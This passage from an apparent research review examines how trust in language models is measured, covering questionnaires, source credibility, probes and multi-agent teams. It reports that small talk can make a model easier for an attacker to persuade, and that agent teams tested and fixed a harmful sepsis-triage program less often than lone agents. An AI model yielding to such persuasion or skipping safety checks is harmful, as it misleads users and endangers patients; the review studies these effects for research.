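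This is the most worrying result in practice, since an attacker could use small talk to make a model give in. It is less clear as evidence of trust. Some of the standing instructions told the trustor to welcome disagreement or to be open to persuasion, so it may simply have followed them. The small talk contained no such instruction and still had an effect, but it was compared with having no earlier conversation. An unfriendly or irrelevant conversation might have had the same effect.

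Buyl and colleagues then ranked the ways of building trust by how well they worked on each measure, and correlated the rankings. The rankings agreed closely for measures of the same type, such as the two persuasion tasks, but correlations between types ranged from low to strongly negative. Small talk combined with standing instructions ranked first for making a model persuadable but last for making it invest. The researchers conclude that asking models whether they trust each other may be misleading.

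People's survey answers also match their play in the trust game only weakly, so low correlations alone would not distinguish models from people. Strongly negative correlations are harder to reconcile with a single state of trust behind all three measures. However, these correlations compare ways of building trust, so they do not show whether a model that reports more trust than other models also acts with less trust.

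### What makes a test of trust valid

The general issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. As Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, psychologists developed the idea because they study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, with noisy tools such as survey questions. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. A trust scale has to pass several kinds of check:

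- **Reliability:** the scale gives similar results when someone repeats it or rewords it slightly.
- **Convergent validity:** scores go up and down with other measures of trust.
- **Discriminant validity:** scores do not simply follow measures of something else, such as generosity.
- **Predictive validity:** scores predict later behaviour that should depend on trust.

In a made-up example, a researcher gives a trust questionnaire to 100 models, along with a reworded version. The models also play the trust game and the dictator game. Later, in a separate conversation, each model works on a project with a partner, and the researcher records how much of the partner's work it accepts without checking. The correlations come out like this:

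| | Questionnaire | Reworded version | Trust game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded version | 0.90 | | | |
| Trust game | 0.50 | 0.48 | | |
| Dictator game | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | |
| Work accepted unchecked | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The questionnaire is very reliable, since the two versions correlate at 0.90. Its correlation of 0.50 with the trust game looks like good convergent validity. But it correlates even more strongly with the dictator game, where trust plays no part. To find out how much of the link with the trust game remains once generosity is taken out, the researcher can calculate a partial correlation:

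(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.01 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.02

Almost nothing remains, and the questionnaire also fails to predict how much work a model accepts without checking it. It consistently measures something, probably generosity. A researcher who had looked only at the first two correlations would have called it a valid trust scale.

Model size can mislead in the same way. Kearns argues that the common abilities researchers find behind many test scores often just reflect size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. If larger models both report more trust and send more money, the two measures will correlate even if neither has anything to do with trust. Repeating the same calculation with size in place of generosity would correct for this.

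Unreliable measures hide real relationships. Random error limits the expected correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and a measure of behaviour only 0.40, the limit is 0.60, so an observed correlation of 0.50 would be impressive.

Researchers often skip these checks when they test language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as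 any definition of trust would be.

### Human tests given to models

Nobody seems to have put a trust scale for models through all of these checks, but researchers have run many of them on other human tests. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (moral values).

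Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items. Reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, had a much larger effect on the models. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire.

Convergent validity looked better. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection, at 0.43, and concern for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37. All three correlations match the pattern in people, but with only 17 models, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.47 runs roughly from 0 to 0.8.

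Test scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour on the realistic tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but often used words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women, which can hurt a candidate's chances. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. Model size may also matter. Within a family of models, larger ones tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but give more biased housing advice, which is enough to produce a negative correlation.

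It is unclear how far this applies to trust. Developers train models heavily to reject racist statements, and questions about whether a colleague is dependable are much less sensitive. But developers also train models to be agreeable, which could inflate a trust score as safety training lowers a racism score. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lists other possible influences on a questionnaire score, including the framing of the prompt and a model's uncertainty about whether a question written for humans applies to it.

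The favourable evidence comes from *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations. The items covered how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each completed the survey 500 times, and 248 people completed it once. All the models except Llama 2 met the usual thresholds for convergent validity. All four met those for discriminant validity, because items on one topic were more closely related to each other than to items on another. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use explained 59.9% of the variation in stated intention to keep buying among people, 44.3% for GPT-4o and 18.4% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 did better than Llama 2.

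The way the researchers produced the 500 responses makes these results weaker than they look. Without intervention, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers started each run with a random item and a random answer, then showed the model all of its earlier answers before each new item. A model shown that it has rated recommendations as useful will probably rate them as useful again. High agreement between items may therefore show only that the model can continue a pattern and can tell which items are about the same topic. That is a real ability, which Li, Lin and colleagues call psychological reasoning, but it is an ability to judge human attitudes.

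"Predictive validity" here means only that one part of the survey predicted another, and the models made no purchases. Even within the survey, the models differed from people. Ease of use had about three times as much influence as usefulness on people's intentions (0.65 against 0.22), while all four models gave more weight to usefulness.

Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency, is high when answers to different items are correlated. According to *ActTraitBench* (2026), models often agree with conflicting statements, which makes alpha an unreliable sign of quality.

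One possible defence of questionnaires is that those written for humans contain the wrong questions for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which were reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the five qualities these groups represented.

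The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.09. Noise in the ratings does not explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Of the five qualities rated, only wordiness showed much of a match (0.40), and that result was uncertain. Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, is the quality closest to distrust. People's ratings of it were the most reliable, but their correlation with the models' own answers was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

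Contreras also found that models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short multiple-choice scenarios about the same qualities. Lerman and Dover's scenarios and the questionnaire used by Buyl and colleagues may therefore measure different things, even when both are meant to measure trust.

### What would decide between them

The supporters have shown that models' answers are often orderly and that related answers go together. The critics mostly accept this. Jung and colleagues found the expected links between questionnaires, and Contreras found excellent reliability. The two sides disagree about whether orderly answers reveal anything about behaviour outside the questionnaire, and the supporters' main study did not test that.

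Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did test it, and found a reason why earlier results were poor. Many studies had used broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. People's stated intentions about a specific act predict it much better, with correlations around 0.47. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific tasks involving risky choices in a card game, giving in to other people's opinions, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

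When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behavior on the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in people. Broad traits did not predict behavior. But a model may act on its earlier answers just because they are still in the conversation. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation disappeared or turned negative in nine of the 11 models. In Qwen 235B it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

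Separation lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to others, the task most like trusting a source. The models gave fairly similar answers about themselves in both settings, but how much they gave in to others changed completely. Assigning personas made the models' answers more stable but did not make their behaviour match those answers. The same mismatch appeared with personas in the trust game.

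A study that could settle the question for trust would have to separate the conversations and ask about specific acts, such as whether the model would use a colleague's figures without checking them. It would also need about 47 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 across them, and Contreras had 25. For a correlation of 0.20, it would need about 194, many of which would be closely related.

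Researchers can work around this shortage when they study trust, because trust is directed at someone. They can compare many trustees for a single model instead of comparing many models. For example, a researcher might describe 200 colleagues with different work records and ask the model how far it would rely on each. In separate conversations, the model would work with each colleague and decide how much of their work to check. It would also decide how large a bonus to give each colleague, as a measure of generosity. Human participants would do the same for comparison, since people's answers may also match their actions only loosely.

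If the model's answers predicted its checking about as well as people's answers predict theirs, even after controlling for generosity, questionnaires would be a reasonable measure of trust for that model. If the answers were reliable but did not predict checking, the critics would be right about trust too. Because both conversations would contain the same description of the colleague, a positive result would not show whether a single state lies behind both responses, which only an intervention inside the model could settle.

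## Which sources a model believes

People also show trust when they accept what someone tells them, at the risk of believing and acting on something false. A language model that answers from web pages, documents or messages has to combine claims from several sources. Researchers can measure how much each source changes its answer.

### Vigilance and selective trust in people

People learn most of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued that people therefore have mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them. They considered dishonesty the bigger problem. Other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so relying on their competence is usually worthwhile. But their interests differ from ours, and they sometimes benefit from misleading us.

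On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and ordinary trust depends on vigilance. Pedestrians on a crowded street trust one another not to collide, but each also watches the others, mostly without noticing.

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people believe claims by default. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read invented facts such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. The effect disappeared when later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter to a reader, such as "Patrick is a good father". People may not bother to check claims that make no difference to them.

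Experiments with children supplied a simple design for studying vigilance. A child watches one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The adults then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child has to choose between the names. In *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, for example, one adult calls the object a "toma" and the other a "mido".

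Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers. Four-year-olds asked the accurate adult, rather than the inaccurate one, for new names and accepted her answers. Three-year-olds preferred a knowledgeable speaker to an ignorant one, but did not favour an accurate speaker over an inaccurate one. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) discuss the possibility that three-year-olds did not do so because they find it hard to understand that someone can hold a false belief. They also suggest that children may keep a statistical tally of each adult's accuracy. Corriveau and Harris (2009) write in *Choosing your informant* that even three-year-olds can keep track of accuracy when the task is easier, for example when the adults stay in the same places and the experimenter repeats what they said.

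Children use other cues too. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that four- and five-year-olds prefer a confident speaker to a hesitant one. But when the confident speaker had been wrong before, older children were more likely than younger ones to favour the accurate, hesitant speaker. An abstract on PhilArchive reports that most four-year-olds trusted a reliable informant but ignored her when she contradicted what they had seen themselves. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, children preferred an informative speaker to one who said only tautologies, even though tautologies are always true.

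### How far a source should move a belief

Suppose that a forecaster predicts each week whether a river will rise, and was right in 18 of the past 20 weeks. If the forecaster is equally likely to err in either direction, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next prediction is true:

p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Here p is the listener's probability before hearing the prediction, and r is the forecaster's reliability, 0.9. A listener who starts at 50% should move to 90%. Another forecaster, who was right in 10 of 20 weeks, has a reliability of 0.5 and should not move the listener. The two forecasters' effects differ by 40 points, or slightly less if the listener allows for luck in such a short record.

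How much a listener should believe a claim also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. A listener who thinks a claim only 5% likely should raise that to 32% when the better forecaster makes it. Agreement from an independent source is further evidence, but hearing the same source repeat the claim is not.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models these two records. The prompt listed 20 weeks of river forecasts by two informants in an invented village, along with the outcomes. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely new claims were to be true. The table shows how much higher they rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

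| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models favoured the better forecaster on new river forecasts, as four-year-olds favour the more accurate speaker when learning new words. Two models came close to the 40-point benchmark, although it assumes that they started at 50%.

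The other two columns show how far the record carried over to a different subject. The informants explained events in the village, such as a recurring fever, by natural causes (conditions in the goat pens) or spiritual ones (spirits of the burial ground). Five models applied the record to natural causes and barely to spiritual ones. Some rated the spiritual claims near zero from the start, which limited how much the record could change their ratings. This does not explain GPT-5's result, because its starting rating was about 5 and the difference would have been about 27 points instead of 3.5 if the record had counted in full. Guan also had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5.

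Limiting a river forecaster's authority in this way is reasonable. More surprisingly, when the better forecaster said the forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, that forecaster's advantage on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points in all six models, although the record was the same. Models that only counted successes would not have reacted this way. In two of the models, crediting intuition reduced the advantage about as much, so those two may have been responding to the lack of a checkable method.

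### Preferences among kinds of source

Most sources come without a track record, so a listener has to judge them by what kind of source they are. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers first recorded the probability of each answer with no source named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. They used 7,440 pairs in both orders, so a preference for whichever table came first could not explain the results.

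Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies came first in the overall ranking. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed the ranking: when the same social media user's table appeared twice, models preferred it to a government agency's table, a shift of about 30 percentage points. Two users with identical tables produced a shift of about 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only about 6 points. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, whereas by Bayes' rule the number of people should matter more. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, when they judge a statement to be more accurate because they have encountered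 it before.

Direct questions did not always reveal these preferences. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the source a model identified as more credible was not the one it favoured when choosing between facts.

Attributing a statement to an unnamed person can make a model give it less weight. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and measured how far it moved a model's estimate of a related claim. The study tested 15 configurations, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The first wording moved the estimates by 16 to 29 points on average, and the second moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations. Jhang does not say whether this reduction is too small, because the data specify only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate.

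### Judging a source and using the judgement

A listener may give a bad source too much weight because she misjudges it, or because she judges it correctly but ignores that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a real news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, in either direction. They used 132 sites that varied in popularity and reliability, and measured reliability with a composite of published ratings.

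Over almost 670,000 trials, the models hardly distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the more reliable one moved the answer further only 51% to 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The size of the change in the answer had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models were less swayed by figures that would move their answers further from the truth, but they were no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5 was among the newest models in the test.

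In another version, models rated the site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings correlated 0.41 with the published ones, so they judged the sites moderately well. The size of the change in their answers correlated 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the published ones. The models therefore judged reliability imperfectly and also made only partial use of their own judgement. These results apply only to this version, in which asking for a rating had already drawn attention to reliability. With the plain question, models probably used their judgement even less.

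A perfect correlation would be the wrong target, because a model that knows the answer should keep it no matter who disagrees. The benchmark also lacks a human baseline. Most of the 299 American language model users surveyed by Ashkinaze and colleagues agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source, but people may not do this themselves.

A vigilant listener also checks whether a claim makes sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models do this, using over a million trials. In each trial, the model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a figure, then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, sometimes supported an estimate with impossible statistics. For example, the analyst reported 75% customer retention from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. With that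 sample size, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require a sample of about eight million.

Every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review this claim on its own. In the threads, however, a lone dissenting analyst who cited impossible statistics still gained about 74% as much extra influence as one who cited valid statistics, averaged over three subjects. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can detect fabricated statistics but do not use this ability when combining sources.

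Support for this conclusion varies across the three subjects. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on Claude Opus 4.5. An equal share would be 25%.

| Subject | Flaw identified in isolation | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
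| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On customer retention, Opus gave the impossible statistics no credit, which is what Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did almost exactly the same. On marketing, the models rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation, so that case is weak evidence that they fail to use an ability they have. The best evidence of this is on disease prevalence, where Opus nearly always caught the error in isolation but still gave the analyst more influence because of it. The comparison is also limited because the isolated prompt asked for a statistical review, while the thread asked for an estimate. People likewise find more errors when they proofread than when they read for content.

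Some models still endorsed the analyst after questioning the statistic. Sonnet questioned it in 29% of the threads about customer retention and endorsed the analyst in about half of those. Telling models to check that the statistics were consistent often lowered their reliance on valid statistics too, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. Opus was more discerning. With this instruction, its reliance fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones, on a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely.

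### Where models and people differ

Researchers can use Turkish grammar to study trust in a source without asking about it. Turkish speakers choose between two past-tense endings, roughly *-DI* for events they witnessed or are sure of and *-mIş* for events they inferred or heard about. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, had 75 native speakers complete sentences that cited either a trustworthy source, such as a text alert from the municipality, or an untrustworthy one, such as the lady next door. The speakers used *-DI* in 48.5% of sentences with a trustworthy source and 36.5% of those with an untrustworthy one.

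Ten language models did not reliably follow this pattern. Many of their completions used neither ending. When Gemma 3 27B used one of the two, it chose *-DI* 98.5% of the time for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for untrustworthy ones, compared with 67.7% and 51.8% in people. Another model, Orbita, shifted in the opposite direction. When the models only had to choose between the two endings, eight shifted in the human direction and none in the other, but no single result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With about 100 sentences per condition, that test would often miss a shift as large as the human one. None of the ten was a leading commercial model, so the study provides little evidence about those.

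Guan found a clearer difference between models and people. In an earlier experiment, people in 24 countries had rated meaningless but profound-sounding statements, which the researchers attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. In Guan's sample of 301 participants from that experiment, the scientist scored 4.34 out of 7 for credibility and the guru 3.69. Six models rated the same statements, both as themselves and in the role of each participant. They rated the guru higher in ten of the 12 comparisons and tied the two speakers in the others. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the guru's rating fell in all 12. The models seem to find a speaker more credible when the vocabulary suits that speaker, whereas people gave the scientist more credit even for spiritual language. However, Guan used only two statements of each kind.

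In Guan's other comparison, people's confidence in one of their own religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind it a mystery. When models answered as those same people, the change was between −0.25 and +0.09. For scientific beliefs, confidence fell by at least a point in both people and models.

The contrast between children and models is less clear. As children get older, they learn to discount a confident speaker who has been wrong, while models often credit an analyst who only sounds rigorous. But adults make the same mistake as models. Pradhan and Goley cite an experiment in which a meaningless equation made research seem better to non-experts.

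### Unchecked work in teams of AI agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a file system. Agents in a team depend on one another's work and may check too little of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) explains this as diffusion of responsibility, a concept from social psychology based on studies of bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In the paper, the term means that a model working in a team fails to prevent a harm it would prevent alone.

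One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases, but also a cost limit that made that goal impossible to meet, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a lone agent did the whole job, or a team did it, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

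Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any discovered that it was harming patients, and whether any tried to fix it. All three behaviours were less common in teams. Averaged across models, the lone agent's advantage was 24.1 points, and it fell to 3.9 points after a statistical adjustment for these behaviours, which therefore accounted for 84% of the advantage.

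Most of that 84% comes from attempts to fix the program. Adjusting for testing alone reduces the advantage to 18.4 points, so less checking accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. Whether agents try to fix a dangerous program is also nearly the same measure as whether it ends up safe, and the model that labelled the transcripts was shown the outcome. On another task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one of five models.

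The interventions are better evidence. On the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped most models. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not close the gap, as one would expect if sharing responsibility among everyone weakens it.

None of this shows that the agents trusted one another. An agent might skip a check because it expects its colleagues' work to be good, or because the check is outside its assigned task. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, since agents that go beyond it can also cause harm. An experimenter could test between these explanations by telling the agents that one colleague's earlier work contained serious errors. If they then checked that colleague's work more than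 the others', their expectations about colleagues would be at least part of the explanation.

### Trust or weight

Nearly all these experiments measure the weight that a model gives to a source, meaning how far the source's claim moves the model's answer. Calling this "trust" suggests something more, because a listener can give a source a lot of weight without trusting it at all. For example, a forecaster who was wrong in 18 of 20 weeks has a reliability of 0.1. If this forecaster predicts that the river will rise, a listener who thought the chance was 50% should lower it to 10%, which is as large a change as a forecaster with a reliability of 0.9 would produce.

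Trust in a speaker also involves honesty and goodwill. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that even three-year-olds prefer the testimony of a kind person to that of a malicious one, a year before children in the same research understood that what a liar says is false. The three-year-olds were therefore reacting to the speaker's character, not working out who was likely to say something false. The model studies offer no comparable evidence. Schuster and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute preferences to models as entities, and suggest that models pick up people's credibility judgements from their training data.

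The most suggestive result is that models are less likely to believe a forecaster on other subjects if the forecaster attributes predictions to a river spirit. The models responded to something about the source besides its accuracy, although a judgement about the forecaster's method would be enough to explain this.

To adapt the test that compares a lie with an honest mistake to sources, an experimenter could use two news sites with the same overall error rate. One makes errors at random, while the other is wrong only when the truth would hurt its owner's business. A model that only estimates accuracy should doubt the second site on stories about the business and believe it on everything else. Many people who caught the site lying would believe it less about everything. The experimenter could also let the model look up the facts, with a penalty for each lookup. If the model accepted the penalty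 to check the dishonest site even on subjects where that site had never been wrong, "weight given to a source" would no longer adequately describe the model's behavior.

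## Reading trust from a model's internal activity

Researchers use games, questionnaires and tests of source use to infer trust from a model's output, but they can also look for it in the model's activations. In 2026, one study trained classifiers on the activations of three models to identify trustworthy texts, and another compared one model's concept of trust with five human theories.

### Probes and concept directions

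A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, records the activations at one place in the network and adjusts the probe until its predictions fit the labels. The model itself does not change. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight, add the results and a constant, and turn the total, *s*, into a probability:

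P(trustworthy) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a text produces the activations 2 and 1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.3, and the constant is −0.5. Then *s* is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability is 69%. Real probes have hundreds or thousands of weights, enough to fit chance patterns in the training texts, so researchers measure accuracy on texts left out of training.

A concept direction is easier to compute. The researcher averages the activations for texts that show a concept, averages them again for texts that show its opposite, and subtracts. If stories about trust average (5, 3) and stories about distrust average (2, −1), the trust direction is (3, 4). Suppose the same procedure gives (4, 3) for competence. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions agree, by multiplying them number by number, adding the products and dividing by the two lengths (here 5 each):

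(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.

### Trustworthy and untrustworthy reviews

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) examined whether the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B reflects how trustworthy a text seems to readers. The texts were 1,400 accounts of an expensive purchase, collected from 700 Americans for *The PEACE-Reviews dataset* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2023). For *Understanding Annotator Perception*, Yeo and Jaidka later had crowd workers rate each account twice for trustworthiness and averaged the two ratings. An average of 3 or more out of 5 counted as "high".

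Each layer of these models contains 28 or 32 attention heads, units that gather information from earlier tokens. Yeo and colleagues trained a separate probe on every head, using 80% of the accounts, and tested it on the remaining 280 or so. The best head reached 66.5% accuracy in Llama, 61.8% in Qwen and 66.9% in Mistral. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the models picked up trust signals from their original training, without anyone teaching them to.

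Llama and Mistral have 1,024 heads each and Qwen has 784, so the best head in each model could score well partly by luck. If every probe were useless, half of the test accounts were "high", and the heads and accounts were all independent of one another, each probe would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 280), or about 3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such probes would typically score nearly 60%, about 3.2 standard deviations above average. In one search out of 20, the best score would exceed about 61.5%.

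The best heads in Llama and Mistral score well above that limit, but Qwen's best head is barely above it. The scores in the appendix also imply that the classes were slightly unbalanced, with about 55% of the test accounts being "high". A useless probe therefore gains slightly by answering "high" more often than "low". This raises the limit to about 62.5%, which is more than Qwen's best head achieved.

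Assuming independence could overstate or understate the role of luck. Heads in the same model share information, so there are fewer independent chances for a lucky score. But the accounts come in pairs by the same writer, so the test set is effectively smaller and luck matters more.

The best head's score overstates its accuracy, even when the signal is real. If 100 independent heads each had a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score on 280 accounts would be about 67% by chance. A fairer method is to choose the head using one set of texts and report its accuracy on another.

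Shuffling the labels is a better way to estimate how well the best head would do by chance, because it requires no assumption about how the heads are related. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for probes of geographical knowledge. For the reviews, a researcher would shuffle the ratings, retrain every probe, record the best head's score and repeat this several hundred times. Yeo and colleagues report no such control and no correction for the number of heads.

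A probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and shuffling would not reveal this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for it by giving each word a random part of speech. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the simple probe and 4.5 for the complex one, so the complex probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model.

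A probe trained on the reviews could memorise writers. Each writer wrote two accounts, and under an ordinary random split, about 80% of the test accounts would have the same writer's other account in the training set. A control task could test for memorisation by giving each writer a random label and checking whether probes trained on one account predict that label from the other. Keeping both of a writer's accounts on the same side of the split would prevent the problem.

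### What the review probes may have found

The instructions told each model that it was an evaluator of trustworthiness and asked it to answer "high" or "low". The probes read the activations at the last token, just before the answer, so they may have detected the answer the model was about to give. That answer would still contain information about trustworthiness, but detecting it would not show that models register trustworthiness when nobody asks. The study also cannot show that the signal comes from the original training, because all three models had been trained further as assistants.

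The signal could also come from the wording. Qwen's best linear probe was in layer 25, but its best nonlinear probe, which scored 65.5%, was in layer 2, where a model has done little processing beyond individual words. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only word counts and the length of each account would help test this. However, two crowd workers' ratings are a noisy measure of how trustworthy a text seems, and noisy labels lower the accuracy of any probe, so the signal may be stronger than a modest score suggests.

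Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for other psychological qualities. Fairness, certainty and the relevance of the purchase to the writer's goals were easy to decode, while difficulty and control by circumstances were harder. They take this as support for psychological theory, because the first group matters more to trust. But they compared the qualities by F1, which combines the share of "high" texts a probe finds with how often its "high" predictions are correct. F1 rises when "high" texts are common, even if the probe has learned nothing.

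The writers' own ratings in the dataset show how large this effect could be. The table counts "medium" and "high" ratings as "high" and gives the F1 score of a probe that always predicts "high".

| Quality | Share rated medium or high | F1 of always answering "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 84% | 0.91 |
| Goal relevance | 67% | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 63% | 0.77 |
| Difficulty | 48% | 0.65 |
| Control by circumstances | 40% | 0.57 |

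The three qualities that Yeo and colleagues found easy to decode are also the most frequent labels. The exact shares in their test may differ, but label frequency could explain much of the pattern without any connection to trust.

### One model's concept of trust

Debnath and colleagues computed concept directions in GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model not trained as an assistant. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories that showed it and 100 that showed its opposite, all about two software engineers called Katherine and Alice. The researchers averaged GPT-J's activations over the tokens and stories in each set, took the difference between the two averages, and averaged the resulting directions over all 28 layers. They then compared the direction for "Katherine trusts Alice" with those for the concepts in five theories of trust.

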